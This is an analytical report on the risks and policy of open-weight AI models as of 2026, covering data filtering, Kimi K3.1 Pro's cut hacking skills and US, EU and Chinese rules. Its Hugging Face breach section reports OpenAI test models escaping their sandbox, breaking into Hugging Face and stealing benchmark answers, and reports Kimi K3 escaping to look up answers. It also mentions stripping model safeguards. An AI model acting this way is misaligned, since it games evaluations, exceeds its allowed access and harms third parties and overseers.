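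That is a large improvement, but at the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assumed, the computing needed to train a model this small on 300 million tokens would cost roughly $15 to $70. Collecting suitable text might cost an attacker more than that. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who combined retraining with supplied information.

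In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on filtered text and actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Filtering training data has had mixed results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the model still did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. Wallace and colleagues suggest a possible upside, which is that attackers may gain little by adding the biology data back. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better for a whole scientific field than for a narrow topic or a behavior such as rudeness.

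It is also unclear how well the method works on other kinds of model. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open biology models, left viral data out of their training. Nobody had measured how much retraining would restore the missing ability in such models, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which sets out to do so. It cites one encouraging result from language models of up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models. Those models are far smaller than Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion weights.

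### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a model near the frontier, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training text and from the exercises used in later training, but kept general programming. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

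| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Much of hacking is programming, and K3.1 Pro scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a programming test. A developer can leave out documents about attacks more easily than it can stop a model that programs well from working out how software fails.

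The cuts look more useful in marginal terms. Moonshot's model scored lower than DeepSeek's on this test, but would have beaten it by almost five points without the cuts. However, 81% is the score of the model as released, so it does not show how much of the lost ability an attacker could restore, which OpenAI tried to measure with gpt-oss.

### What a benchmark score shows about harm

Kimi K3's performance in government tests depended heavily on the task. TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% on a hacking benchmark, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The benchmark included 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome on these tasks, which is being able to run any code, while the strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 tasks on average. However, the security company Irregular reports in *Assessing Kimi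 K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 solved several bounded tasks, including a browser attack, and was particularly good at adapting published techniques.

A model's failure on hacking exercises can be more informative than its success. Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly probably lacks skills it would need for an attack of its own, whereas one that does well may still fail against a real target. Even the simulated networks that AISI uses, which require long chains of steps, contain vulnerabilities for the model to find. Real networks may also have people watching them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but making them on a live system would probably attract attention.

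A low score can also mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full abilities. Scores do not measure how many people want to do harm or whether they could have done it with another tool.

The testers switched off the outside safeguards on the American closed models, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, and the difference in what an attacker can obtain from them may be smaller than the difference in scores.

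### Research on released weights

Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally and how well it resists tampering. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues point out that weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Some experiments, such as simulations of online behavior that include abuse, require a model without safety filters.

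But access to weights is not always necessary or sufficient for safety research. Testers found the fault in GPT-4o even though it is a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues could not have tested filtering with weights alone, because they had to compare models trained on different text. They used a published dataset and model design, then released their own models so that others could continue the work. The case for openness is stronger for fully open research models like these than for weights released with little information about training.

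### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers over a weekend and reached some internal data and several passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first sent the records to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The records were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

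The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to reconstruct the attack. This took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials had to leave the company. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals reduced so that it could measure their full ability. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers.

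GLM-5.2 clearly helped, though Hugging Face has reason to stress this because its business depends on open models. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. With that access earlier, a closed model might have done the analysis just as well, but Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to another company during the attack. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but adds that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

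OpenAI, an established company, caused the attack with models that it controlled, so this kind of accident can happen without released weights or new developers. Keeping the weights private did make the response easier, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model afterwards, which it could not have done to copies that other people had downloaded. Open models can misbehave in the same way. Constantin reports that in August Kimi K3 also escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online.

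### Developers, users and the best released model

The harm from deliberate misuse depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed, and how much damage each success does. The number of users mainly affects how many people try, while the capability of the best available model mainly affects their chance of success and the damage they can do. The number of developers affects harm less directly, through the models they make available.

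Whether the number of users or the capability of the models matters more depends on the kind of harm. Image models have long been able to produce sexual pictures of real people, so that harm now grows mostly with the number of people who use them that way. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to Casper and colleagues. Very few people would try to make biological weapons, and the danger depends on whether any released model can get them past the difficult steps. The first model that can do so would add far more danger than one that only matches models already released.

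OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026 by warning that open models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The warning is consistent with the rapid rise in test scores, although OpenAI competes with Z.ai and its own models had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Defenders also benefit from better models, and they have some time to prepare because open models trail closed ones by months.

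Additional developers matter most when one of them tries to be careful, because an attacker can choose the most capable released model. On Moonshot's test, its cuts lowered its own model's score by 9.5 points, from 90.5% to 81.0%. But DeepSeek's model, which scored 85.7%, was also available, so the best score open to an attacker fell by only 4.8 points, about half as much. If a third developer had released a model that scored 90%, the best score would have fallen by only 0.5 points.

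This kind of risk grows more slowly than the number of model adapters. Once one person has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, others can download it without any skill, so further versions add little. An adapter who gives a model a dangerous new ability can add more risk, which is why OpenAI tested for this possibility. Application builders add almost nothing to what an attacker can already download.

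Most of this evidence comes from tests. Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but cautioned against treating that as proof of safety. The best-documented harm is abusive images, which came from models far weaker than today's and did not require a frontier developer or a race between developers.

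## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models in the United States

The US government considered restricting open-weight models two years before Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the question urgent. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president, recommended against immediate restrictions. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence about the models' abilities and risks, evaluate that evidence regularly, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

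In *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, the report's chapter on competition, NTIA expected released weights to bring more companies into the market for applications, because a start-up could avoid both the cost of developing a model and the fees for using someone else's. A start-up with its own copy also couldn't be cut off by a closed model's owner for becoming a rival. But NTIA thought released weights were "unlikely to substantially impact" the makers of the most advanced models, since computing power would stay scarce. The government's planned computing resource for researchers had a requested budget of $2.6 billion over six years, far less than Meta alone expected to spend on chips in 2024.

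NTIA also warned that openness could make the market look more competitive than it was, with many companies along the supply chain but a few controlling most of the computing power and skilled staff. It relied on public comments and academic papers rather than a count of new companies, and said the effect on upstream markets needed further study.

### Kimi K3 and the two July letters

The first dispute of 2026 was about distillation. In an April memo, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The memo also called legitimate distillation important to the industry. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary process in which the government could examine powerful models for up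 to 30 days before release. The order did not authorise mandatory licences.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tests, though Moonshot acknowledged that K3 did not match the best closed models overall. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that American export rules keep from Chinese companies. A White House official called the reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

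Two groups of companies wrote to the government within days. On July 22, the newly formed Little Tech Association sent a letter from 179 founders and member companies. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, the letter's two main requests were strong American open-weight models and continued access to the open-weight models "already available worldwide".

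The second letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), appeared on July 24 with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Mistral. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed that weekend but Anthropic did not. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed. The letter warns against "premature restrictions on open models" but does not mention China or Moonshot.

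Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27. After that, the US government could still have limited who hosted or used K3 in the United States, but it could not have recalled the model.

### What the government decided

As of late November 2026, the US government had not banned Chinese open-weight models, and it had left American ones out of its main testing programme. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences against distillation and support for American alternatives. Officials had discussed several stronger measures. The table combines reports from Axios, Zhou and a November 18 Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

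| Measure | Last reported position |
|---|---|
| Add more Chinese labs to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist | Officials dropped the idea in 2025 and had not adopted it by mid-October 2026 |
| Make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Officials considered an executive order and dropped it |
| Use supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | The Commerce Department circulated a draft in summer 2025, and officials dropped it |
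| Sanction companies that steal American technology through distillation | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised this in July 2026, but no sanctions had followed by mid-November |
| Make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Officials were discussing it in November 2026 |

Putting a company on the Entity List makes it harder to sell chips and other technology to that company, but does much less to stop Americans from using weights it has already published. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, in January 2025, and Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the July breach. This suggests that Axios overstates the effect of a listing when it says one would effectively cut off American access without a licence.

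The White House showed leading AI companies its testing framework on August 4. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and leaves out American open-weight models, although officials could include them later if their abilities improve sharply. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and suggested changes, according to Fortune (2026).

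The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable when the developer cannot undo the release. The exemption also makes NTIA's advice harder to follow, since that advice depends on the government having good evidence about open models. Government testers can examine a model once its weights are public, but by then they can only warn people about it. Moonshot's K3 went through British and American tests before its weights were released, so a Chinese open-weight model received more scrutiny before release than the framework provides for an American one.

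Later in August, the White House listed 15 technologies critical to national security. Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, notes that open-weight AI was not among them.

Congress put more pressure on users of Chinese models. On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. Their recommendations fall under five headings, including building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are running, and punishing illicit distillation.

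### Arguments about entry and control

The July 24 letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. It also says that customers gain control because they can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier. These benefits go to those who adapt models or build applications.

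The letter also makes the larger claim that open weights increase competition among model developers themselves. This is true only if releases help companies make new base models or help existing developers stay in business. The letter gives no figures for this claim or its other claims about market entry. It also calls for the government to give start-ups more access to computing and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools, which suggests that free weights alone are not enough for start-ups.

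An example from outside the letter would support the larger claim. According to Huxiu's *中国开放权重与美国AI产业* (2026), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the American company Thinking Machines Lab had trained its open model Inkling with help from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, a Chinese release made it easier for an American company to build its own model. But Masad runs a different company, and Thinking Machines was already well funded.

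Axios observes that a company's business tends to predict its position. Nvidia, for example, has an interest in selling chips. Only about a third of the letter's first 25 signatories make base models, and most of the others sell software, computers or security services, or invest in companies that do. OpenAI and Google don't fit the pattern, since both signed but keep their best models closed. They gave up little by signing, because the letter does not commit anyone to release anything.

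Lambert and Xu's *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (2026) made a similar case on June 19, four weeks before Moonshot announced K3. They call open-source AI "the only counterweight" for customers who want an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. They expect that limiting it because of China would hold back American education and innovation and push other countries towards Chinese models. Anthropic had recently reduced its most advanced model's abilities when customers used it to improve other companies' models. Lambert and Xu treat this as an abuse of market power. It resembles NTIA's example of a supplier cutting off a rival.

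Their evidence comes from ordinary software such as Linux and Android, where many companies built on a shared base but few made a new one. But Lambert and Xu's argument does not depend on having many model developers. A handful of good open models could give customers an alternative, as long as someone keeps paying to train them.

They concede that open models with frontier abilities may need monitoring, but otherwise share Zuckerberg's view that openness makes models safer. The comparison with software is weaker in this argument about safety than in their argument about competition.

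### How much start-ups depend on Chinese models

The Little Tech Association's letter is mainly about existing companies. Its argument holds only if many American application builders and model adapters rely on Chinese weights and could not easily replace them. As evidence of that reliance, the association offered a survey, reported by Huxiu, in which nearly half of the start-ups that responded had products running directly on Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

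Huxiu does not report how many start-ups the association surveyed or how it chose them. If most were its own members, the survey probably overstates the industry's dependence on Chinese models, because start-ups that use those models have the most reason to join a campaign against a ban. Huxiu also reports that Chinese models accounted for more than 30% of the tokens that American companies bought on OpenRouter in every week after February 8, with a peak of 46%. That supports the survey's general finding, but OpenRouter attracts customers who shop around for low prices, so the share may be lower among American companies as a whole.

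A more dramatic figure has circulated on both sides of the debate. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80% of the start-ups that pitch to the firm with open-source AI build on Chinese models. A July letter from Senator Cotton's office cites a report that nearly 80% of all American start-ups do so, which appears to be the same estimate without the restriction to start-ups using open-source AI. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, Casado's estimate would mean that 20% of start-ups built on Chinese ones.

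There is less evidence that start-ups could not switch to other models. Suhail Doshi, an association member who founded the start-up Particle, predicted that a ban would cause "hundreds of companies that instantly die". A company that rents an unmodified Qwen from a host could move to an American open model or a closed one after some rewriting and testing. A company that has fine-tuned Qwen would also have to repeat the fine-tuning, so a ban would hurt companies that adapt models more than most companies that only build applications on them.

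The association's other description of a ban, an "intelligence tax" on the industry, is more plausible. Nagle and Yue estimate that losing every open model in 2025 would have raised total spending on AI models by a few per cent at most. Use of Chinese models has since grown greatly, and the cost would fall mostly on the companies that use them. Some start-ups with thin margins might well close, though neither the survey nor Doshi's prediction shows how many.

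### The security case

The House committees also worry about dependence, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees expect Chinese developers to raise prices or tighten licences once customers depend on them.

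This argument depends on there being many American users, not many developers. The committees collected documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and concluded that American companies already use Chinese models widely but that much of this use is hard to track. Documents from three companies cannot establish how common such use is. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that American providers host the few Chinese models it uses.

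The comparison with Huawei also has limits. A company that holds a model's weights can keep running them whatever the developer does, and it can replace them without any work on radio towers. But the committees are right that a model can be harder to find than an antenna, because someone can download it, adapt it, rename it and put it into another product. The committees estimate that replacing a model can take months.

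The committees' argument about misuse depends on what the best open model can do. They cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged that model too dangerous for general release. They add that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. They conclude that Chinese models no longer trail by a safe six months in cybersecurity. However, five months is not much less than six, and Epoch AI's October estimate of the lag was longer.

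The committees also point to an actual incident, in which attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports the committees cite, the attackers used an open-source hacking tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than a benchmark score, but it does not establish the marginal risk, because the attackers might have succeeded with older tools or by tricking a closed model.

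The third part of the case is alleged copying. The committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models. If Chinese labs rely heavily on those answers, a count of model makers overstates the number of independent competitors. But the models being copied are closed, so a ban on using open weights would not stop the copying and would only reduce what the copier could earn from the result. Zhou reports that Anthropic took a more direct approach in October by restricting customers' ability to edit past conversations, which makes it harder to extract a model's reasoning.

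In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) questions whether American restrictions could achieve much. Krikorian is chief technology officer at Mozilla, which signed the July 24 letter. Krikorian argues that a company can revoke access to a model only for its own customers, because that power comes from a service contract, and that most developers of leading open-weight models are beyond the US government's reach.

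The argument requires strong model makers in other countries, and the performance lists show several. It is less convincing about measures that take effect before a model is published, because those makers still need chips, many of which are American. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

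### Anthropic's conditional support

Anthropic's absence from the July 24 letter led some people to accuse it of wanting a ban. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, had already written that the leading closed labs wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. An unnamed source told Axios that leading labs or their allies had proposed a ban to the administration every three to five months, but did not say which labs.

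Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. He added that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been the goal.

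Anthropic instead wants export controls on chips, a crackdown on distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026). The case for testing does not depend on the number of developers, since one dangerous release is enough to cause harm, and testing the models would supply the evidence for that case. Export controls and a crackdown on distillation would mainly slow Chinese model makers. They would affect developers who adapt models or build applications only through the models that the Chinese companies could no longer produce. Both measures would also help Anthropic commercially, whatever its motives.

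If a closed model fails the test, its owner can add monitoring and limit who has access. The developer of an open-weight model that fails has to remove the dangerous ability, as Moonshot tried to do with Kimi K3.1 Pro, or keep the weights private. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and a rule that allows only harmless open models could then exclude the most capable ones without banning open weights as such.

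### Whether to wait for harm

Alexander expects open-weight AI to be unsustainable in the long run, but opposes putting political effort into a ban now. Alexander argues that governments are reluctant to pay for protection against a future disaster but quick to react, or overreact, after the first serious incident. Safety advocates should therefore push for early action only where waiting for an incident would be too late.

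Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets that condition, because such a system would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks criminal hacking does not meet it, because attacks would cause billions of dollars in damage and the government would step in long before the internet became unusable. He applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most terrorists who have tried to use them have failed, and AI should make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a modest attack would lead to a ban before a catastrophic one was possible.

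This argument makes no claim about how many developers open weights attract. It does need enough attackers for a small disaster to come before a large one. Suppose that attempts happen at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that *t* years pass between the first useful help from AI and catastrophic help. The chance of at least one attempt in that time is

1 − e^(−*rt*).

If the gap is one year, a warning is almost certain with one attempt a month, but the chance falls to 39% with one attempt every two years. Hacking is far more common than once a month, so the argument works well for hacking. Biological attacks are rare, and Alexander acknowledges that there might be none during the gap, but he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier.

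Another difficulty is that the median number of deaths is zero in Alexander's own evidence, Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by groups other than governments. If AI doubled the effectiveness of a typical attack, the attack would still kill nobody, and investigators might not notice that AI had helped. The warning would have to come from one of the few attacks that would have succeeded without AI.

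A late ban would also leave the existing weights in circulation. That matters less if the model behind the first incident is only slightly dangerous, as Alexander expects. But people could keep improving it by fine-tuning it or connecting it to better tools, and foreign developers might continue releasing stronger models. Alexander's plan therefore works best if there are few capable developers, mostly in countries that would join the ban.

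The attacks on South Korean banks are a first, limited test of the prediction. About six weeks later, American officials were discussing whether companies should have to disclose their use of Chinese models, which is far from panic. But the victims were abroad, and the reported harm was much smaller than in the disasters Alexander had in mind.

### European and Chinese rules

The European Union's AI Act treats most open models more leniently than closed ones, but not the most powerful. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on their models. The Act waives this duty for models released under a free and open-source licence with public weights, although their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose systemic risk do not get the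 waiver, and they must assess and reduce serious risks whether or not they release the weights.

Kimi K3 is probably above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ training operations. EconoTimes reports that 104 billion of its weights are active for any one token. At that size, training on 16 trillion tokens would reach the threshold, and Moonshot had already used nearly as many for the much smaller Kimi K2. Even if K3 were below the threshold, its licence would probably disqualify it from the waiver, because under the European Commission's guidelines a licence is not open if large users need separate terms.

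The guidelines also distinguish those who make models from those who adapt them, which the American letters and the House committees mostly do not. Someone who modifies a model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model at the 10²⁵ threshold, that is more than 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly as many as Kimi K2's entire pretraining run, and almost nobody who fine-tunes a model uses close to that many.

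On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne reported that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simpler licensing for other open-source exports. Companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba could then keep releasing weights abroad, but a new release could still need a licence, which the Chinese government could delay or refuse. The House committees say that government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. American start-ups could therefore lose access to new Chinese models even if the U.S. government never bans them.
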